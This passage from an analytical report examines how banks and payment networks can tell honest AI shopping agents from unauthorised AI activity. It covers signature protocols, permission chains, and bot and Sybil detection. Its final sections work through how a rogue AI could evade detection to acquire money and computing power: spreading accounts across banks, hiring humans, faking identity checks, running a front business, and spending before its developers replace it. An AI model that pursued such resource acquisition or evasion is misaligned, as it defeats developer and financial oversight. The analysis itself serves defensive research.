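Speed is also becoming a weaker sign of fraud. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that authorised agents make it useless, since an agent can legitimately carry out hundreds of transactions in seconds. FICO sells fraud detection, and the claim seems overstated. An honest agent has no reason to try 1,000 cards, so speed combined with many declined payments still points to card testing.

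### Agents that shop for their owners

Until recently, few private customers had software that could choose a product and pay for it. Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and by late October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had used it, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that shopping was its most common use. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* adds that about a quarter of users used it daily and over a quarter had shopped with it, spending more than $200 per purchase on average. At least 2.5 million people had therefore shopped with a single agent within about six weeks.

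An older fraud system would have flagged some of these purchases as suspicious. According to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*, Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta manages, and keeps working after the customer closes the app. It asks the customer to approve a purchase, then pays through Link, a Stripe service that creates a new card number for each transaction. A shop popular with Muse users could therefore receive a stream of unfamiliar card numbers from the same few internet addresses, much as it would during a card-testing attack. The main difference is that most of the payments would go through.

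Customers approve purchases when they are awake, so the payment record should show a daily rhythm, as it does for some of the x402 payers. The payment record could then look human even though the session looks automated.

OpenAI made its personal agents, called dots, available to more subscribers on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also describes a ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, that lets a dot pay in online shops. The customer must approve every purchase, and the wallet hides the card details from the dot and the shop. So far, the wallet is available only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the US.

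With the customer's approval, a dot can also use a saved password to log in to websites from its own cloud computer. If a customer let it log in to their bank this way, the bank would see a login with the correct password from an unfamiliar computer, which is also how many account takeovers begin.

Companies disagree about whether to allow such agents. PayPal and Shopify have agreed to let customers pay through Muse, while Amazon has blocked it from shopping on its site, according to Asianet Newsable's *PayPal Joins Meta's Muse Checkout Ecosystem*. It is also unclear how common this kind of shopping will become. Morgan Stanley estimates that AI agents will spend between $190 billion and $385 billion online in the US in 2030, according to Banker & Tradesman. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that it was too soon to tell how widely people would adopt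 it, partly because many don't trust an agent with their card and others like shopping.

Even if only 1% of the bank's 50 million customers let an agent use their account, a perfect agent detector would flag 500,000 honest accounts along with the 50 that the unauthorised AI runs. Every alert would correctly identify an agent, but only about one in 10,000 would point to the unauthorised AI.

### What banks are buying

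The fraud-prevention firms BioCatch and Feedzai both announced products for this problem in November 2026. According to The Paypers, BioCatch's product, Agentic AI Risk Essentials (AiRE), looks for artificial keystrokes and clicks, unusual browser permissions, the computers that agents run on, and any declaration by the agent. BioCatch says the product also detects agents that run in the cloud, including Muse.

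BioCatch's chief product officer, Ayelet Eliezer, expects banks to choose among three policies: block all agents, admit only those they have approved, or admit any agent. Blocking all agents would turn away customers who have good reasons to use one. If a bank admitted any agent, finding one would no longer be a reason for concern, so the bank would have to judge what each agent was doing. Admitting only approved agents may be a sensible compromise, but it requires a reliable way to recognise them.

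Feedzai combines what agents declare about themselves with evidence from behaviour, the device and the network. Biometric Update reports Feedzai's claim that banks using its technology found 44% more fraud in their riskiest sessions without more false positives, and made 6,000 fewer unnecessary requests for proof of identity per million logins. Those results are useful if they hold up, but they concern fraud in general and don't measure how often the product mistakes a person for an agent, or an honest agent for a hostile one.

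Demand for these products comes from real worry among banks, though much of the evidence for that worry comes from the sellers. *World banking leaders see AI agents as industry’s greatest vulnerability* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by BioCatch, of 1,440 managers who deal with fraud, money laundering, risk or compliance at banks in 25 countries. Of these managers, 84% called AI agents the industry's greatest exploitable vulnerability for the next year. Most (72%) expect it to be very difficult to tell legitimate AI-assisted actions from malicious ones if agents commonly start transactions, and 60% think banking through AI will make traditional defences less effective.

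In the same survey, 80% said their bank had already faced attacks that used agentic AI. That number is hard to interpret, because BioCatch's *Is that your customer, their agent, or someone or something else* also says that most banks lack the tools to recognise most agent activity as it happens. Banks may have identified some attacks afterwards, or respondents may have counted any fraud in which they suspected AI. The survey measures what managers believe, so it is poor evidence of how many agents attack banks.

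The survey suggests that false alarms drive customers away. Of the managers surveyed, 68% thought their bank's handling of fraud and reimbursement had lost it customers overall, and 44% of those (about 30% of everyone surveyed) blamed too many obstacles for customers. Wrongly challenging customers who use agents would presumably drive away more.

### A signed request

The simplest way to recognise an honest agent is to let it name itself in the headers of its requests, but anyone else can put the same name there. Fingerprint, another company that sells agent detection, commissioned a survey of 300 leaders at financial firms, and 79% said they had found a malicious bot that got past a defence by posing as a legitimate AI assistant or search crawler. Yet 52% of the firms checked only basic headers.

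A declared agent can prove its identity more reliably with a digital signature. The company behind the agent creates two linked keys. It signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret. It publishes the public key, which lets anyone check the signatures but not make them.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this could work across the web. The proposal, known as Web Bot Auth, is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each request carries three extra headers. The first contains the signature, the second lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it, and the third gives the web address where the agent's company publishes its public keys. The site fetches the key from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.

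The address serves as the agent's identity, so a company can replace its keys without losing its reputation. Sites can allow, limit or block an address, much as they already do with internet addresses.

A signature doesn't automatically protect the details of a payment. The minimum version covers little more than the site's name, so someone who intercepted a signed request could reuse its signature on a different request to that site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the exact page and the contents of its request. This would be sensible for payments, but the draft doesn't require it.

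Meunier and Major state that a valid signature under the protocol doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised its request. A criminal could publish a key at an address and sign every request correctly. If sites blocked that address, the criminal could set up another.

### A registered key

Card networks add a register of agents they have approved. Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, to help shops let in genuine shopping agents without admitting malicious bots. The protocol uses the same type of signature as Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that each approved agent gets its own key, and the shop, or a company that protects its site, checks the signature against Visa's register.

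According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop makes that check by rebuilding the signed text from parts of the request and testing it with the agent's public key. The test fails if someone has altered a signed part on the way.

The agent also tells the shop whether it wants to buy a product or get details about it, and whether the customer already has an account there. It can include payment information too. Visa calls the agent's stated purpose "agent intent", but a fraud investigator who asks about intent wants to know whether the purchase is honest.

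Mastercard likewise requires agents to register and pass verification before they can use its Agent Pay service. Registration makes it harder for a removed agent to return under a new name, since its operator has to get approval again. The protection depends on how carefully the network checks applicants and how quickly it removes agents that misbehave.

### A permission from the customer

Neither the signature nor the register shows that the customer agreed to a particular purchase. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide that evidence. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), builds the record from a chain of signatures.

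Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls from a certain shop for less than $300. A provider first signs a credential that links the customer and their card to a key on the customer's device. This credential lasts about a year. The customer then sets the price limit and the permitted shop, and the device signs these conditions together with the agent's public key. This permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent has chosen the products, it signs the final purchase with its own key, and that signature is valid for about five minutes.

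The shop receives the part about the products, and the card network receives the part about the payment. A code links the two parts, so the agent can't show the shop one basket and get payment approved for another. If the total came to $340, the check would fail.

When the customer is present for a purchase, the process is shorter. The customer sees the final basket and price, and the device signs them. The agent only passes on the approval, which lasts about 15 minutes.

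This could have prevented the journalist's unapproved $31 egg purchase, provided he had set a lower limit. But software can enforce only some of the customer's wishes. Under the specification, a program can check the amount, shop and recipient, but the colour, size and brand are only for information, so an agent could buy the wrong racket for $290 and still pass the checks.

The chain also depends on who controls the customer's device. If an AI could use the key on that device without the customer, it could write its own permission. A fingerprint check before each signature would make this harder, though a customer could still approve a misleading request.

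### Suspicious without a signature, or safe in the crowd?

If honest agents declared themselves, undeclared ones could stand out. Suppose again that 500,000 of the bank's 50 million customers use agents, and that an unauthorised AI runs 50 more accounts without declaring itself. The detector flags 90% of agents and 0.1% of people, and the bank ignores any agent that has declared itself.

| Share of honest agents that declare | Honest agents flagged | People flagged | Alerts that are right |
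|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450,000 | 49,500 | 1 in 11,100 |
| Half | 225,000 | 49,500 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 99% | 4,500 | 49,500 | 1 in 1,200 |

Declarations make each alert about nine times as informative if almost every honest agent takes part. They don't prevent false alerts for the 49,500 people whom the detector mistakes for agents, because those customers have no agent to declare. At best, declarations make the bank's alerts roughly as informative as they were before its customers began using agents.

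Perhaps few honest agents sign their requests today. Meunier and Major warn that most web requests have no signature and that a missing one is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. That is true of a missing signature by itself. It becomes informative only if nearly all honest agents sign and other evidence shows that the visitor is an agent.

The opposing argument is that honest agents make a hostile one harder to detect. Experian's *The New Identity Challenge Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents can use ordinary digital tools to open accounts or route payments, so that malicious activity looks like routine automation. Experian, a credit-data company, sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in this warning, but the table supports it. In the first row, the bank gets ten times as many false alerts as it did before its customers used agents.

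Signatures may not stop a hostile operator from hiding among honest agents. BioCatch says the most worrying agents are the least likely to announce themselves, but a hostile operator may be able to use one that does. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's provider signs its requests, and Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify individual people, to protect their privacy. If a thief used a popular shopping agent with a stolen password, the signature would therefore be just as valid as when the owner used it, and the bank in the table would ignore the thief's activity as well as the owner's.

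The argument for declarations is strongest when the threat is unknown software that can't get a trusted key, and much weaker when it is an AI that already works for the customer through an approved product and then exceeds its instructions. A bank that stops watching agents once they have declared themselves would miss that AI.

A signed permission is more useful in that case because it restricts what the agent can buy, however normal its behaviour looks. If the permission allows the agent to spend up to $300 at one shop, the agent can't use it to buy $3,000 of computing power. But customers can still pay without an agent, so an AI that could pass for the customer would need neither a signature nor a permission.

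## What can still be seen when behaviour is imitated?

An AI that passed for a human customer would still need an account, a source of money and somewhere to send it. If it ran several accounts, links between those accounts might also expose them. Investigators can look for such evidence without deciding whether any single account looks human.

### Accounts that move together

Two accounts that each look normal can look suspicious when compared. DeBot, a program that monitored Twitter from August 2015, searched for accounts that acted at the same moments for too long to be run by separate people. It needed neither labelled examples nor the text of the posts. Its developers, Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, report in *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities* (2017) that it had found 700,000 bots by February 2017.

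With enough accounts, some pairs will match by chance. Let N be the number of accounts, n the number of consecutive posts that a pair makes in step within an hour, and q the chance that one account acts when the other does. Chavoshi and colleagues give the chance of at least one false match as

p = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)(1 − 2qⁿ) … (1 − Nqⁿ)

The reasoning resembles the birthday problem, in which two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday because the group contains so many pairs. With a billion accounts and a q of 0.25, about 450,000 innocent pairs would qualify if DeBot required only 20 matching posts. If it required 40, the chance of even one would be about one in 2.4 million.

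The formula assumes that people act independently, but payments with a common due date, such as wages and rent, aren't independent. Excluding those payments may leave few to compare. Two accounts that each make two payments a day need at least 20 days to match 40 times.

Synchrony is also easy to avoid, as Chavoshi and colleagues acknowledge, but operators can overlook some of it. Two accounts whose overall activity looked unrelated over 18 hours were deleting old posts in perfect synchrony.

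Accounts with different timing may still follow the same routine. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, looked for shared routines among *Sybil* wallets, which one operator runs while posing as many separate users. A common motive is to collect several shares of a token giveaway. The researchers turned each wallet's history into a string of symbols for the gaps between transactions, the functions it used and the steps each computation took. They then compressed the strings with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Two histories with the same routines take up little more space together than one does alone. With C for compressed size, the distance between histories x and y is

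NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If each history compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,200, the distance is 0.2. If they have little in common and need 1,900 bytes together, it is 0.9.

In samples of 900 wallets, a third of which were Sybils, about 75% of the ten wallets most similar to a given Sybil were also Sybils, more than twice the share expected by chance. But the measure counts any Sybil as a match, even one run by a different operator, and all the Sybils came from one giveaway in 2022.

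Bartnicki and Chudziak also disguised the Sybils by changing some gaps between transactions, inserting ordinary-looking transactions and swapping neighbouring ones. At the highest noise level, which affected half of the transactions, the compression method still recognised 98% of Sybils, compared with 82% for a conventional trained classifier. Both methods recognised 100% without noise, but in the main test they labelled only about 70% and 80% of wallets correctly, so the camouflage test may have been unusually easy. An AI agent could also write a new routine for each account, which would leave less to match than a copied script.

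### Following the money

Someone who runs many accounts usually has to put money into each one. *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore recommends starting a search for linked wallets by grouping those whose first deposit came from the same address. The analyst next groups wallets that traded in the same direction in more than half of all time periods over 30 days, then sets aside known exchange wallets and looks for clusters in the remaining funding records. The analyst would still need identity records to establish who owns a wallet.

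*Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026) applied similar methods to pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency token within seconds. The data covered 200,443 launches over 88 hours in September 2026. In about 100,600 cases, one address had funded at least three wallets that then bought the same token. In 40% of these cases, wallets also sent money to a common destination soon after selling.

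Timing alone would have been a poor guide to which wallets were working together. When Gafarov linked all wallets that had bought the same tokens early at least three times, 94% of the linked wallets fell into one cluster, presumably because many unrelated traders buy the same newly launched tokens. Links based on shared funding, joint signatures or direct transfers were more selective, and wallets connected in these ways went on to buy together 27% of the time, compared with 0.6% for equally active random pairs. But these links didn't improve predictions of joint buying once Gafarov accounted for how often a pair had already bought together. Gafarov treats the groups as hypotheses about coordination and doesn't claim that one person owned the wallets in a group.

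Funding records can also be incomplete. In a team of 126 wallets, only 35% received any direct transfer during the 88 hours. The others may have had their money beforehand, which could be concealment or ordinary preparation. Money leaving the team was easier to see. The team sent about 2,664 SOL, Solana's currency, to outside addresses, and 63% of it went to five of them. Another group of 45 wallets paid more than 24,000 addresses, which looks more like a service with many users than one operator collecting profits.

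Keeping the accounts' money separate is harder than varying the timing of their transactions because the accounts serve a common purpose. An AI that bought computing power from outsiders would pass the value-closure test, but its accounts might all pay the same supplier. That would be revealing if the supplier were small, but a large cloud company has so many customers that a few hundred more would hardly stand out.

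Another difficulty is that each bank sees only part of the chain. *Project Hertha*, by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested how much a payment system's wider view would help. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with about 1% of the accounts involved in money laundering. Working alone, the banks found 44% of these accounts. With risk scores from the payment system, they found 49%. For types of scheme missing from the training data, the scores raised the share found from 33% to 41%.

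The benefit was greatest for schemes that spread across many accounts and banks, and the payment system did much worse on schemes with few accounts. Each method flagged 1% of all accounts, so even with the extra scores about half of the flagged accounts were innocent. Examples of known schemes also helped. On the payment system's data, a model trained on them found 31% of the accounts in new schemes, while a model that only looked for anomalies found 5%. A model trained on known launderers might therefore catch an AI that moved money as they do.

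Checking each payment separately can miss a scheme. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten AI agents in a simulated market and assigned some of them manipulative roles. One had to launch a token, get another agent to promote it and then sell. In one run, an automated check blocked four of its attempts to sell. The check flagged the fifth but did not block it, and by the end of that round the agent's holding had fallen to zero. Each request was a simple trade, and the researchers could reconstruct the scheme only by linking messages, accounts and balances.

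### Who opened the account, and on what device?

An AI that can invent a typing rhythm still needs an outside source to verify its identity. *ZAPs* (2026) cites a classic result by the computer scientist John Douceur that a system open to everyone can't stop one actor from creating many identities unless it relies on outside proof of who its users are. Without that proof, the system can only make extra identities harder to create. Banks get this proof from "know your customer" checks, which usually involve an identity document and often a selfie.

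AI may be able to defeat the weakest of these checks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which a model has to generate a selfie and a matching photo of a fake document to fool a simple identity check. AISI considers this ability crucial for a rogue AI to gain access to the traditional financial system. A check that only compares two pictures is easier to fool than one that reads a passport's chip or consults official records. But even a check that perfectly identifies the applicant when an account is opened doesn't show who will control the account a month later.

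An account's age is hard to fake quickly. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six newly created wallets that made about $1.2 million betting on Polymarket, a prediction market, in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024. Their newness, together with the timing and size of the bets, suggested inside information. Newness alone isn't proof, because honest customers also start with new accounts. An AI can also avoid having a new account by waiting for its own to age or by taking over an old one, although a takeover may abruptly change the account's behaviour.

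Devices can provide stronger evidence. Many phones contain a secure chip that creates a secret key when the customer registers the phone with the bank. The chip signs later logins or payments with the key but never lets software copy it. An AI on a distant server with only a stolen password couldn't produce the signature. To run 500 accounts that each required a different phone, it would need access to 500 phones.

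The signature identifies the phone but doesn't show who is using it. Herodotus, the malware that types slowly, operated banking apps on victims' own phones, so a chip could have signed the criminals' payments too. An AI agent on the customer's computer might have the same access. Banks also need another way to let in customers who lose their phones, and an attacker may find that easier to exploit than the chip.

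### When a person acts for the machine

An AI could get around several of these obstacles by having a person act for it. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on February 20. Software had submitted 99 of them, 52 with an API key and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.

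The software posted in bursts. The median gap between its jobs was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for jobs posted through the website, and one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Several accounts also reused templates, so their job titles were nearly identical.

Some jobs contained *callback addresses*, where workers had to submit their results for a program to collect. One was 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means "this computer". A worker on another computer couldn't have used it to submit results, so a program had probably inserted its own settings without anyone checking them. A human programmer could have made the same mistake.

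These signs are good evidence of automation but weak evidence that an AI was acting on its own. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that people can use API keys too, and that a person may be directing an AI connected through MCP. They couldn't rule out a human operator even for an account named "Cursor Agent", which seemed to be outsourcing programming tasks from inside a code editor. The website's label doesn't help, because 300 of the 303 jobs are labelled "human". The 99 jobs are a minimum for automated posting, because software can also operate the website, but independent AI agents could have posted far fewer.

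Some of the jobs would have supplied verified accounts, which identity checks are meant to make scarce. One offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Others offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for signing up to exchanges that require identity checks. These are only advertised prices, and workers had filled a tiny share of the places on the site, so the study doesn't show that anyone could reliably buy accounts this way.

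If an AI hired a person to open an account and make a payment, the identity, phone and typing would all be genuine. The timing would be human too, because the person would choose when to act on the AI's request. Someone who received a request at 3 a.m. might not pay until their lunch break. That delay would hide the AI's own timing, much as chat bots passed timing tests when they waited for people's messages. The same is true when an AI deceives someone into paying, and that person may sincerely believe the payment was their own idea.

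The payment may still be unusual for that customer. Money might arrive and leave within minutes, or several people with no apparent connection might pay the same new recipient. The BIS Innovation Hub included both rapid movement of funds and abrupt changes in behaviour among the warning signs in its simulation. Each helper has also seen the instructions and could become a witness, keep the money or call the police. A marketplace may also have a record of the job.

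### What staying unnoticed costs

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) concludes that detectors are more likely to catch a large group of coordinated accounts than a single sophisticated bot. An AI could therefore make itself harder to find by using fewer accounts, but it would then have to spend less money or take longer.

Suppose an AI wants to spend $10 million, and an account attracts attention if it pays out more than $20,000 a month. With S for the total, c for the monthly cap and T for the number of months,

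accounts needed = S / (c · T)

It would need 500 accounts to finish in one month. These form 124,750 pairs, and any pair might reveal a link, such as a shared device or source of money. The table assumes that each pair has a one in 100,000 chance of revealing a link in any given month.

| Time to spend $10 million | Accounts | Pairs | Chance that at least one link comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
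| 1 month | 500 | 124,750 | 71% |
| 10 months | 50 | 1,225 | 12% |
| 50 months | 10 | 45 | 2% |

The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and real links wouldn't be independent, because one mistake could expose many accounts at once. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the exact number. Halving the number of accounts leaves about a quarter of the pairs, so the risk roughly halves even though the accounts have to run for twice as long. The AI has to wait longer, though, and four years is a long time for a system trying to get computing power before its developers replace it.

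The price of identities would matter much less. At the advertised $150 each, 500 accounts would cost $75,000, less than 1% of the money they were supposed to move.

The risk also depends on who can compare the accounts. If the AI spread its 500 accounts evenly over 50 banks, each bank would have ten of them, or 45 pairs. In total, the banks could check only 2,250 of the 124,750 pairs, and the chance of finding a link in the first month would fall from 71% to about 2%. A payment system or card network could compare accounts at different banks.

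### One lawful business account

A patient AI may not need any of these accounts. It could run a genuine online business with its owner's consent, perhaps even as a declared agent. A successful software company can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on computing power, and pay its bills automatically, without arousing suspicion. An AI using only one account would leave no synchronised activity across accounts and no group of wallets with a common funder.

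Nobody seems to have tested detection in this situation. The BIS Innovation Hub left company accounts out of its simulation, and its network analysis was weakest when a scheme used few accounts.

The AI would still give up some independence. The business would have to earn the money, and the bank could freeze all of it with a single decision. A company also normally needs a named owner or director, whom the bank identifies when it opens the account, and somebody has to be responsible for its taxes. If the AI bought more computing power than the owner had agreed to, the bank would see an established customer paying a real supplier. An owner who checked the bills would be better placed to notice.
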